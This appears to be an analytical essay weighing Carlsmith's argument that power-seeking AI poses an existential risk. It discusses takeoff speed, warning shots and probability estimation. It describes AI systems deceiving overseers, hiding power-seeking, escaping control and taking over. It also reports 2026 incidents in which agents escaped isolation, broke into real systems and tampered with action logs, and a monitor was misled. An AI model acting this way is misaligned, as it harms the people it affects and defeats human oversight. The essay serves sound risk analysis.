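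The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the trillion dollars is a total across all failures. Two thousand failures costing $500 million each would reach it, and each would cost a fortieth of what Boeing lost directly on the 737 MAX. A large company might risk a failure of that size for a sufficiently profitable product.

### Premise 5: permanent disempowerment (40%)

Garfinkel complained that he didn't know exactly what "permanent disempowerment" covered. Carlsmith replied that he mostly imagines people dying out, or living under an AI government that imprisons or persecutes them. He also includes futures in which people aren't persecuted but lack the resources and opportunities they would otherwise have had, especially on the scale of space. If people could still direct large amounts of resources as they liked, he wouldn't call them disempowered.

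In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". AI systems might dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them. They might incapacitate people, who could then no longer build decent lives from day to day. Or they might disenfranchise humanity, so that people no longer influence how civilization develops. Carlsmith's premise is mainly about disenfranchisement. Even a comfortable population could count as disempowered if it had permanently lost its say over everything important.

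Carlsmith describes several obstacles a misaligned system would face in gaining power. It would have to hide its activities from companies, banks and governments that monitor for them, and large-scale research or manufacturing is hard to hide. To run more copies of itself, it would have to compete with others for computing power, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. How much money it could raise would depend on its starting position and its competition. It would also have more trouble controlling factories and power grids that need human workers than automated ones, so the danger grows as the economy becomes more automated. Its main advantage might be coordination, because copies of one system could share information and work together much better than groups of people do.

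All of this depends on the defenses of the time. A system that could get past the computer security of 2021 might fail against that of 2050, which other AI systems would help to run. A system that beats the best individual humans doesn't necessarily beat the best human organizations with good tools. Carlsmith offers these points as illustrations. He describes no specific route from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which makes his 40% harder to check than most of his other numbers.

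### One system or many

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single AI to take over the world. Humans compete with each other and no single person or country rules the Earth, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. Carlsmith also imagines a world dominated by powerful AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. These systems keep each other from winning, but humans still lose if no human institution can compete with any of them. In general, he thinks the human position is shaky once nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and also drive most scientific and economic growth.

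In his replies to Garfinkel, Carlsmith said he gives most weight to two kinds of scenario. In one, some group of AI systems gets so far ahead that it can take nearly all the power, a lead that Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power separately within a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, and people fail to coordinate against them. He was more hopeful about scenarios in which people lose power more slowly, because they would have time to notice and respond.

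*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that hope. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Institutions gradually stop needing people. Governments might also use AI to shape culture and behavior, which could make it harder for people to organize. None of this requires AI systems to seek power together. If they only do what their designers intended, the outcome also falls outside Carlsmith's premises, and his 5% estimate excludes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts say too little about the social domains they add to the debate. This seems fair, since people have often noticed a slow loss of power and fought it, for example through elections and strikes, and a full account should explain why they would fail this time.

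Bales points to a different gap, which is that one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Instrumental convergence is about power in the sense of the ability to get things done. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains this kind of power, but so do the patients. AI systems might also do better by trading with people than by using force, because force invites retaliation and, in a world with many AI systems, people could side with some against others.

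Bales recognizes that this comfort has limits. Land and other resources are finite, and a system that reshapes the world for its own purposes may leave less room for people. Systems far more capable than humans would have little to fear from us and little use for our labor, so they would have less reason to control us but also less reason to trade with us. He concludes that AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical ways require extremely powerful AI. He considers the case for expecting that speculative.

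### The case for correction

Carlsmith uses *correction* to mean that people notice misaligned power-seeking and stop it. This could be as easy as shutting down a system that a laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, or very hard if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Carlsmith thinks people may well contain even quite harmful failures, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. Each failure would also change the conditions for the next one, because companies would recall products, legislatures would pass laws and governments might sign treaties. A frightening enough incident could lead to worldwide bans that would seem out of the question beforehand.

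This kind of restraint has precedents. After several well-known accidents, countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power than they might have, and were probably worse off for it. Carlsmith thinks nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. People have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an invited reviewer who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, went further, arguing in his answers to Open Philanthropy that societies are far too cautious about new technology. His example was that no country ran human challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The first country to do so might have had a vaccine at least six months sooner, which would have been a huge competitive advantage. Carlsmith found this helpful but noted that some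 examples point the other way, such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities to study them.

Aschenbrenner also expected plenty of help from other AI, because by the time APS systems arrive, the world would be full of capable narrower systems, including ones that specialize in defending computer networks. He thought governments could also stop a rogue system by blocking chip shipments or bombing its data centers, since AI needs so many chips. Carlsmith agreed that good defensive AI would be a great help, but he thought that systems able to plan might have the advantage over tools that can't. He was less convinced by the argument about chips, because training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a finished system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. Governments might also not know where it was running,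 or might hesitate to attack a data center that belonged to a company or another state.

The precedents are encouraging, but less so than they first appear. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, and few people had much use for human cloning. Premise 5 assumes that premise 2 is true, so people have strong reasons to want the technology and may have no good substitute.

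### How correction could fail

Safe systems may be slower, weaker or more expensive than risky ones, in which case careful developers fall behind unless everyone agrees to accept the same drawbacks. Researchers call these drawbacks an *alignment tax*. The tax affects defense as well as business, because people who use safe but weaker AI to stop dangerous AI are at a disadvantage.

People may also fix the behavior they can see without fixing its cause. If developers penalize a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. Their records would look the same in both cases, and the system might learn from the penalties which lies they can detect.

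Some failures could stay hidden for years. A system with long-term objectives might keep doing useful work long after its release because trying to seize power isn't yet worth the risk. That could change if other misaligned systems threw society into disorder, so several systems might turn against people at about the same time without agreeing to.

If correction fails, people might still be able to compromise with the system. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many hidden copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet. They might prefer to let it keep some limited domain. He doubts that such an arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and would continue to have chances to gain it.

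Carlsmith's 40% is a compromise between these considerations. Damage equal to six Hurricane Katrinas is far short of the end of human control, but a world that has let AI failures get that far is already in serious trouble. Soares saw a much smaller gap between premises 4 and 5. A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave much lower numbers here than Carlsmith.

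### Aschenbrenner's comparison with states and companies

Aschenbrenner cut the 40% to 20%, mainly because the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims. One of his examples was China, which he considered very misaligned and probably power-seeking, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Another was Amazon, which is also very powerful and whose goals are not those of humanity as a whole. Other states, competitors and laws keep both in check. He expected the same to happen with misaligned AI unless one system suddenly became far more capable than everything else, or many systems deceived people in the same way for years. He found the second possibility hard to believe because the American and Chinese militaries, for instance, would have strong reason to make sure their AI systems would fight each other.

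Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can still compete. He thought they might learn to build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would be excellent. Without such systems, they might still compete through other advantages, such as existing armies, control of chips and simpler AI tools. He expected these advantages to be temporary at best if AI kept improving.

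He also thought that many systems could be misaligned at once without a conspiracy. If nobody knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Telling a misaligned system to fight another doesn't solve this, because its owners must still control what it does, and they will want to give it more power so that it wins. He didn't assume that people would correct every power grab short of world takeover, either. A system that escaped and quietly made money online might become another problem the world lives with.

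The comparison with states is good evidence about agents that are roughly equal to their rivals and depend on people, but a misaligned AI might not depend on people. China needs workers, soldiers and officials, and Amazon needs customers and staff. All of these people can refuse to cooperate, and most of them share ordinary human values.

History is less reassuring about unequal agents. The European empires of the nineteenth century competed with each other, but by 1914 they controlled nearly all of Africa. Rivalry sometimes protected a weaker country. Siam, for example, stayed independent partly because it lay between British and French territory. The empires eventually fell, in part because they had depended on the people they ruled, who were just as capable as their rulers. Aschenbrenner's comparison therefore supports a lower estimate for the period when AI systems still need people and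 are not far ahead of them, but it provides little evidence about what happens after that.

If one accepts his 20% and leaves the other five numbers alone, Carlsmith's total falls by half, to about 2.6%.

### Premise 6: an existential catastrophe (95%)

The last premise is a judgment about value. Two people could agree on everything that would happen after AI systems took power and still disagree about how bad it would be. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

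Carlsmith gives the sixth premise 95% because he doesn't expect unintended objectives to match what people ultimately care about. An AI system that maximizes clicks would probably create a future with very little human happiness, even without any malice. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve this either. If a computer is programmed to lose at chess, making it smarter won't make it try to win. Bostrom calls this idea the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

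Aschenbrenner put this premise at only 50%. He thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so the systems that took over would mostly be ones whose faults were too slight for people to care about. His example is an AI that maximizes a country's economic output, correctly understood, and neglects opera. He compared this to a political party one dislikes winning an election. He also thought AI might have better values than ours. Evolution is a crude process not directed at morality, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he argued that training might do the same.

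Carlsmith rejects both arguments. He thinks that in most cases where the first five premises hold, people will badly want to stop what is happening and be unable to. Economic output and human welfare go together only under present conditions, and a system that pushed output to the extreme would probably break the connection. As for evolution, he sees no reason why training a system to maximize clicks should give it anything like human morality. He thinks the right values for us depend on what we in particular care about, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to share them.

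Aschenbrenner also seems to discount the same futures twice. His 20% for premise 5 already mostly leaves out takeovers by slightly misaligned AI, so he shouldn't lower premise 6 because of them too. The possibility that AI has better values than ours could still justify a lower estimate there, but that is the harder of his two arguments to believe.

Garfinkel settled on 75% for different reasons. Competition might force all advanced AI systems to develop similar traits, whether or not anyone solves alignment, in which case a takeover would change the distant future less than it seems. A misaligned system might also refuse to give up power but otherwise rule well, like a benign dictator. Carlsmith wouldn't count this as disempowerment if people could still use plenty of resources as they wished.

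Garfinkel's remaining reason is that some AI systems might be conscious, or matter morally in some other way, and people might treat them terribly. People might enslave them, keep their numbers far too low or create systems that suffer. If people would never give up power voluntarily, losing it by accident could be better than keeping it.

Carlsmith accepts that some AI systems may deserve political rights, and that sharing power with them may be the right path for humanity. But he wants people to choose that path only after they have learned which systems matter morally and what those systems are owed. The systems that seize power won't necessarily be the ones that deserve it. An AI that is very good at taking control may have no experiences, in which case its victory would help nobody.

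Ord's definition of "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that people create. A civilization of flourishing AI systems might therefore fulfill humanity's potential, even if biological humans had lost control of it. Someone who finds that fairly likely should lower the 95% estimate for the sixth premise. Using Garfinkel's 75% reduces the total from 5.1% to 4.1%, and using Aschenbrenner's 50% reduces it to 2.7%.

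## How the argument handles the speed of AI takeoff

Carlsmith's six premises can all be true whether AI capabilities rise over decades or over a few weeks. But his reasons for hope about premises 3, 4 and 5 mostly depend on people having time to learn from failures, so all three probabilities should probably be higher if takeoff is fast. If they do rise together, multiplying one average figure for each premise gives a total that is too low.

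### Five kinds of takeoff

Carlsmith distinguishes five ideas that people often conflate when they discuss takeoff, the transition to much more capable AI. Each can occur without the others.

- *Fast takeoff* means that the transition happens very quickly. It could simply continue an old trend. If the best systems have doubled in ability every few months for years, because companies keep buying more chips, the transition could be short without surprising anyone, and several companies could go through it side by side.
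- *Discontinuous takeoff* means that the transition happens much faster than past trends suggested. It can still be slow. Suppose the trend pointed to a century, and then someone publishes a discovery that lets everybody get there in thirty years.
- *Concentrated takeoff* leaves one group, or a misaligned AI system, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has. A government could achieve this over several decades by steadily outspending its rivals.
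- An *intelligence explosion* happens when AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and capability grows explosively for a time. This may cover only part of the transition. Many laboratories could share a burst of growth that forecasters had seen coming, run out of easy improvements, and need decades for the rest.
- *Recursive self-improvement* means that one particular system repeatedly improves itself. The gains may shrink each time. A system that makes itself 10% better, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on ends up only about a fifth better than it started.

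People also disagree about what counts as fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Bostrom called the transition from human-level to superintelligent AI fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A one-year takeoff is moderate on his scale, but it is effectively fast for Carlsmith's argument, which depends on whether people have time to study a failure and respond to it.

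Earlier writers relied on speed much more than Carlsmith does. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. He warned that AI might go from seeming harmless to far exceeding humans with little notice. Bostrom thought a faster takeoff more likely than a slow one, and argued that a fast takeoff would probably give a single project a decisive lead, after which one system's goals could determine everyone's future.

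Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more gradual catastrophe in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, and systems that seek influence spread through the economy until people can no longer remove them. Richard Ngo based his argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) on the danger of creating a second, more capable species, and he treated takeoff speed as one of several factors that affect whether people stay in control. Carlsmith considers Ngo's analysis the closest to his own.

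### Three meanings of neutrality

Carlsmith's argument is neutral about takeoff speed in the sense that none of its premises specifies a speed. In Premise 5, for example, power-seeking grows until it has disempowered humanity, which could take a weekend or forty years.

Each probability might instead be an average over all takeoff speeds, weighted by how likely each speed is. Carlsmith seems to have intended this. In explaining his 40% for premise 5, he writes that a trillion dollars of damage need not lead to total disempowerment, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". So he was considering more than one speed, and thought the probability was lower for slower ones. But he never gives a probability for fast takeoff, or separate figures for fast and slow takeoff, so readers can't check the average.

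The risk depends on the speed of takeoff, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He writes that all five kinds of takeoff can make an important difference, and he lists very rapid progress as a key way correction could fail. He claims only that the risk remains serious even if none of them occurs.

### How speed affects premises 3, 4 and 5

In estimating premise 3, Carlsmith was counting on years of experience with weaker systems and increasing help from AI. A fast takeoff would remove most of that experience. A practically PS-aligned system also has to behave well on the inputs it will actually receive, which developers will find harder to predict if the world is changing quickly.

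Carlsmith doubted premise 4 partly because smaller failures would come first and people could learn from them. A takeoff of a few months would allow fewer of these failures and leave little time to act on any of them.

A slow takeoff gives people more time to prevent a dangerous deployment, but also more chances to make one. The longer people know how to build APS systems, the more developers will be able to build one, and some of them will be careless. I think the first effect is likely to be larger, but Carlsmith doesn't compare them.

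Premise 5 probably depends the most on takeoff speed. Rapid progress gives people less time to correct failures and disrupts society in other ways while they try. It also makes any lead more valuable. If progress is ten times faster than usual, a company with a four-month lead is ahead by more than three years of ordinary progress. The same applies to a misaligned system that gets ahead of the systems people use to defend themselves.

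Some defenses can't speed up as much as the attacks they must stop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people must manufacture every dose of a vaccine and get it to a patient. The researchers expect defenses to keep up better in computer security, where AI can do most of the work on both sides.

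### Will people get a warning?

A *warning shot* occurs when people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking in a comparatively weak system. Weak systems are worse at predicting what people will catch, so they are more likely to misbehave where someone can stop them. Carlsmith would prefer warning shots to come early, when failures are easier to control and researchers have more time to find the cause. He also expects researchers to provoke some deliberately, in settings they are confident they can control.

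Garfinkel thought gradual progress was a reason for optimism. In remarks from 2020 that Carlsmith quotes, he said that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same horrible way and have time to work on solutions.

Carlsmith considers it overoptimistic to rely on early warnings. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or they may fix only the behavior they can see. Warnings may also become rarer as systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer, because a capable system can predict which attempts to gain power people would catch. People might then conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence and that newer systems no longer have the problem.

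He adds that the period of obvious misbehavior might be very short or never happen. A system may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see when it would get caught. If so, it could learn to hide its power-seeking almost as soon as it has any reason to seek power, even if AI overall is improving slowly.

Some developers may also see the warnings and carry on, because they think the risk is small or want the profit. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He accepts that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which should make people act faster.

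More time would help with a hard technical problem and might help governments restrain reckless developers. It would help less with hidden failures, because a system's ability to hide them depends on how capable it is, not on how long it took to become that capable. If Carlsmith is right about hidden failures, a slow takeoff is less safe than Garfinkel hoped, and closer in risk to a fast one.

### The incidents of 2026

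In 2021, both sides of this argument had only hypothetical warning shots to discuss. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

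OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. The instructions in these tests told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Carlsmith's list of behavior that should worry people if it appeared in early systems includes lying, breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorized access to resources and manipulating rewards. The 2026 incidents clearly include some of this behavior. The damage was tiny compared with a trillion dollars, and the models seem to have sought access mainly to complete their tests. The incidents are therefore fairly good examples of warning shots, though not of AI systems trying to take over.

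Garfinkel was right that people would get a warning well before a catastrophe, and the companies took it seriously. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the model can carry it out. It later searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

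Newer models also did better. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one test, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement within months, but it is far from solving the problem. Anthropic was unsure how far the results would apply to real situations, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

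The months before the incidents fit Carlsmith's view that people can notice a problem without solving it. Anthropic blamed the incidents on the models' tendency to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and on their willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It had already described milder forms of both faults in its published assessments of earlier models. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the flawed tasks contributed to the incidents, but it has found no single cause.

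The evidence about hidden failures is mixed. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal anything, but OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their records. Anthropic's checks before release also hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's researchers had made a similar mistake. In July they wrote that the models had apparently attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were simulated. In September the researchers said they had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

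Carlsmith also predicted that developers would continue. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its outside tests and most of the paused training, with the new safeguards in place. In the same announcement, it said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to pace AI development as soon as possible. Resuming is what one would expect from a company that wants everyone to slow down but doesn't want to do so alone, though it wasn't necessarily reckless.

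OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the break-in was unprecedented and an important moment for AI safety, and promised a technical report. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the break-in's implications. Governments have taken some action. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. But Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what they must report.

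So far, warnings have led to real improvements but have not stopped the race or fully fixed the models. Whether this is enough depends on how fast AI improves. About eight months passed between Anthropic's earliest known incident and its detailed assessment of what had gone wrong. If AI were improving ten times as fast as usual, nearly seven years' worth of ordinary progress would happen in that time.

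### The narrow range between a trillion dollars and disempowerment

In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. If so, people will rarely get a trillion-dollar warning shot to learn from, and Carlsmith's large gap between premises 4 and 5 makes sense only if progress is gradual.

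Soares expected small improvements in how well a system thinks to suddenly change what it can do. For example, a project might get nothing from a million hours of work by six-year-olds but benefit from a million hours by fourteen-year-olds. If AI is improving in large steps, it could go in a weekend from being able to do serious damage to being able to kill everyone.

Carlsmith wasn't sure that technology usually works like this. The first powered planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. But he found the point about the quality of thinking more convincing. He told Soares that he was sympathetic and had been considering changing premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment.

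In a discussion with Soares, Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet. He expected such a failure to lead to research bans, and perhaps to threats to bomb large computing centers. Soares agreed that it might change people's minds, but thought it too unlikely to count on.

The range of capabilities at which AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not take over is wider than Soares's argument suggests, because thousands of systems far too weak to take over could together do that much damage through fraud and sabotage. But such losses would take time to build up, so this reply works best for a slow takeoff.

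If nearly every system that can do the damage in premise 4 can also take over, one can still keep premises 4 and 5 separate and give premise 5 a probability close to 100%. Soares's objection therefore applies to the 40% that Carlsmith gives premise 5, which is reasonable only for someone who expects a long period of damaging but survivable failures.

### What averaging does to the total

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. It assumes that the probability of a fast takeoff is 25%, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 have the probabilities in the first two columns of figures, each conditional on the earlier premises, as before.

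| Premise | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow | Plain average | After updating on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment much harder | 70% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Failures above $1 trillion | 80% | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 85% | 25% | 40% | 56% |

The plain average gives the fast case a weight of one quarter in every row. For premise 5, it is 25% × 85% + 75% × 25% = 40%. I chose the invented numbers so that the averages match Carlsmith's figures. Multiplied by his 65%, 80% and 95% for the other three premises, the averages give his total of 5.1%.

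But the weights should change as each premise is assumed true. Premise 3 is more likely to be true if takeoff is fast, so its truth is evidence of a fast takeoff. Given premise 3, the probability of fast takeoff rises from 25% to 44%, because the chance that takeoff is fast and premise 3 is true is 25% × 70% = 17.5%, which is 44% of the 40% chance that premise 3 is true. If premise 4 is also true, the probability of fast takeoff rises to 51%. The fast case should therefore have a weight of about one half for premise 5, which makes the probability of that premise 56%, not 40%.

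The corrected total is 7.5%, and calculating the two cases separately gives the same result. With the same figures for premises 1, 2 and 6, the risk is 23.5% if takeoff is fast and 2.2% if it is slow. Fast takeoff has a probability of 25% and slow takeoff 75%, so the weighted average is 7.5%.

The general rule is that when a hidden factor raises the probabilities of several premises together, the product of their averages is too low. For two premises, A and B, and a probability f of fast takeoff, the missing amount is

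f × (1 − f) × (A if fast − A if slow) × (B if fast − B if slow).

For premises 3 and 5, the missing amount is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.045. Their average probabilities multiply to 16%, but the probability that both are true in this simplified case is 20.5%. If fast takeoff raised the probability of one premise and lowered that of the other, the missing amount would be negative and the plain product would be too high. This could happen with premise 4 if slow takeoff mainly gave more careless developers a chance to deploy something dangerous.

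The correction for averaging over takeoff speeds is small for anyone whose probabilities barely depend on speed, such as someone who expects disaster whether takeoff is fast or slow. Soares told Carlsmith that faster AI research might determine whether the final period lasts three months or three years, but that its length mattered much less for survival than how well prepared people were when it began.

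This doesn't prove that Carlsmith's 5% was too low by his own standards, because the 40% he gave premise 5 was meant to assume the earlier premises and may already have allowed for what they imply about takeoff. But he was considering a stronger correlation between premises 4 and 5, which suggests that he hadn't allowed for all of it. He also told Soares that fast or concentrated takeoff was one of the main things that could make several premises true together, and said that a good version of an argument makes such a factor its own premise. For takeoff, that would mean estimating the risk separately for fast and slow cases, as in the example.

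### Is takeoff likely to be fast?

The best direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR estimated the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with their combined benchmark score rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15.

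METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

The AI Futures Project based its forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 largely on this estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of their "AI 2027" scenario. Earlier that year, in the same group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about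 75%. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on recent data from one company.

Christiano, who did much to explain how disaster could happen gradually, has also changed his expectations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

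For an intelligence explosion, AI must improve AI research enough to keep progress accelerating, not just double its rate. Researchers use a number, r, to describe whether this would happen. It is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement supplies more than enough extra AI labor to produce the next one, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI labor available to find them, and progress slows.

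Chan and colleagues, who include academics and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI. If AI did all AI research, r stayed in that range, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident. His model has two requirements. AI must become able to do more of the tasks in AI research quickly enough, or the tasks that still need people will limit overall progress. It must also come to need less computing power to run, and quickly enough, or a fixed supply of chips will have to cover more tasks without supporting many more automated researchers.

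Progress on the range of tasks AI can do looks fast enough. Tadepalli measures it by how long a person would need for the tasks that AI completes with 50% success. On METR's tests, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. By this measure, the return on research effort is 3.45, well above the required 1.

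Efficiency is the closer call. The computing needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research effort, measured by staff, has grown by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale the two growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published evidence, an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of runs. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Almost half the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

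The model leaves out two possible obstacles, the computing power needed to train new systems and to run experiments. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments must grow along with frontier systems. Nobody outside the AI companies seems to know whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more, and researchers might have to wait for them however capable their AI assistants are.

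On the other side, the automation of research is moving quickly. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI finished with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Chan and colleagues, who cite these numbers, think the productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

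AI takeoff could be too fast for people to manage even without an intelligence explosion, and the 2026 evidence makes such a takeoff considerably more likely than it seemed in 2021. That evidence gives weaker support to the idea that one company or system would end up far ahead. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, although a lead of that size would matter much more if progress sped up.

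The total risk in the invented example depends heavily on the probability of fast takeoff. With every other assumption unchanged, raising that probability from 25% to 50% increases the total risk from 7.5% to 12.9%, and raising it to 75% increases the total to 18.2%. Someone who averaged each premise separately would get 9.5% and 15.6% for the 50% and 75% cases, respectively. They would see most of the increase but still underestimate the risk.

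## The charge that multiplying premises gives too low a number

Everyone in this dispute accepts the chain rule, so if Carlsmith's 5% is too low, either some of the probabilities he multiplied are too low or catastrophe can happen in ways his premises leave out. Mishandling the speed of takeoff is one way to get those probabilities wrong. The broader charge is that people who estimate a probability in stages tend to get too low a number, whatever the subject.

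### Nate Silver's six stages

The standard example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump would have to survive the crowded early campaign, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the contest for delegates, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to block him. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2% overall.

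By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two remained, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that the last two stages must then have had probabilities of something like 90% and 80%. He thought such numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up.

Unlikely things happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong. Yudkowsky allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it concerns what Silver should have expected *if* Trump had already won four times. Replacing the last two 50% probabilities with the market's 74% raises the total from 1.6% to 4.6%. Even this comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because traders knew how comfortably Trump was winning, not just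 that he had got that far.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a problem that could be seen before the result was known. Seventeen candidates entered the race, and each had to get attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If the same reasoning gives each of them a 2% chance, the total is only 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. An equal share would have been 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls. According to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Silver explained that he had acted like a pundit and attached numbers to off-the-cuff guesses instead of using a statistical model.

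### Three ways to go wrong

Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" covers three mistakes, and an estimate can suffer from one of them without the others.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is updating too little on the earlier stages. A forecaster has to imagine a world in which Trump has won everything so far, and ask how that candidate would do next. Silver was probably still picturing the Trump of August 2015. Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake even when they know they should use conditional probabilities, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing one.

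People also forget that an outcome may not need every stage on the list. If it doesn't, the product leaves out some of the ways it could happen. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

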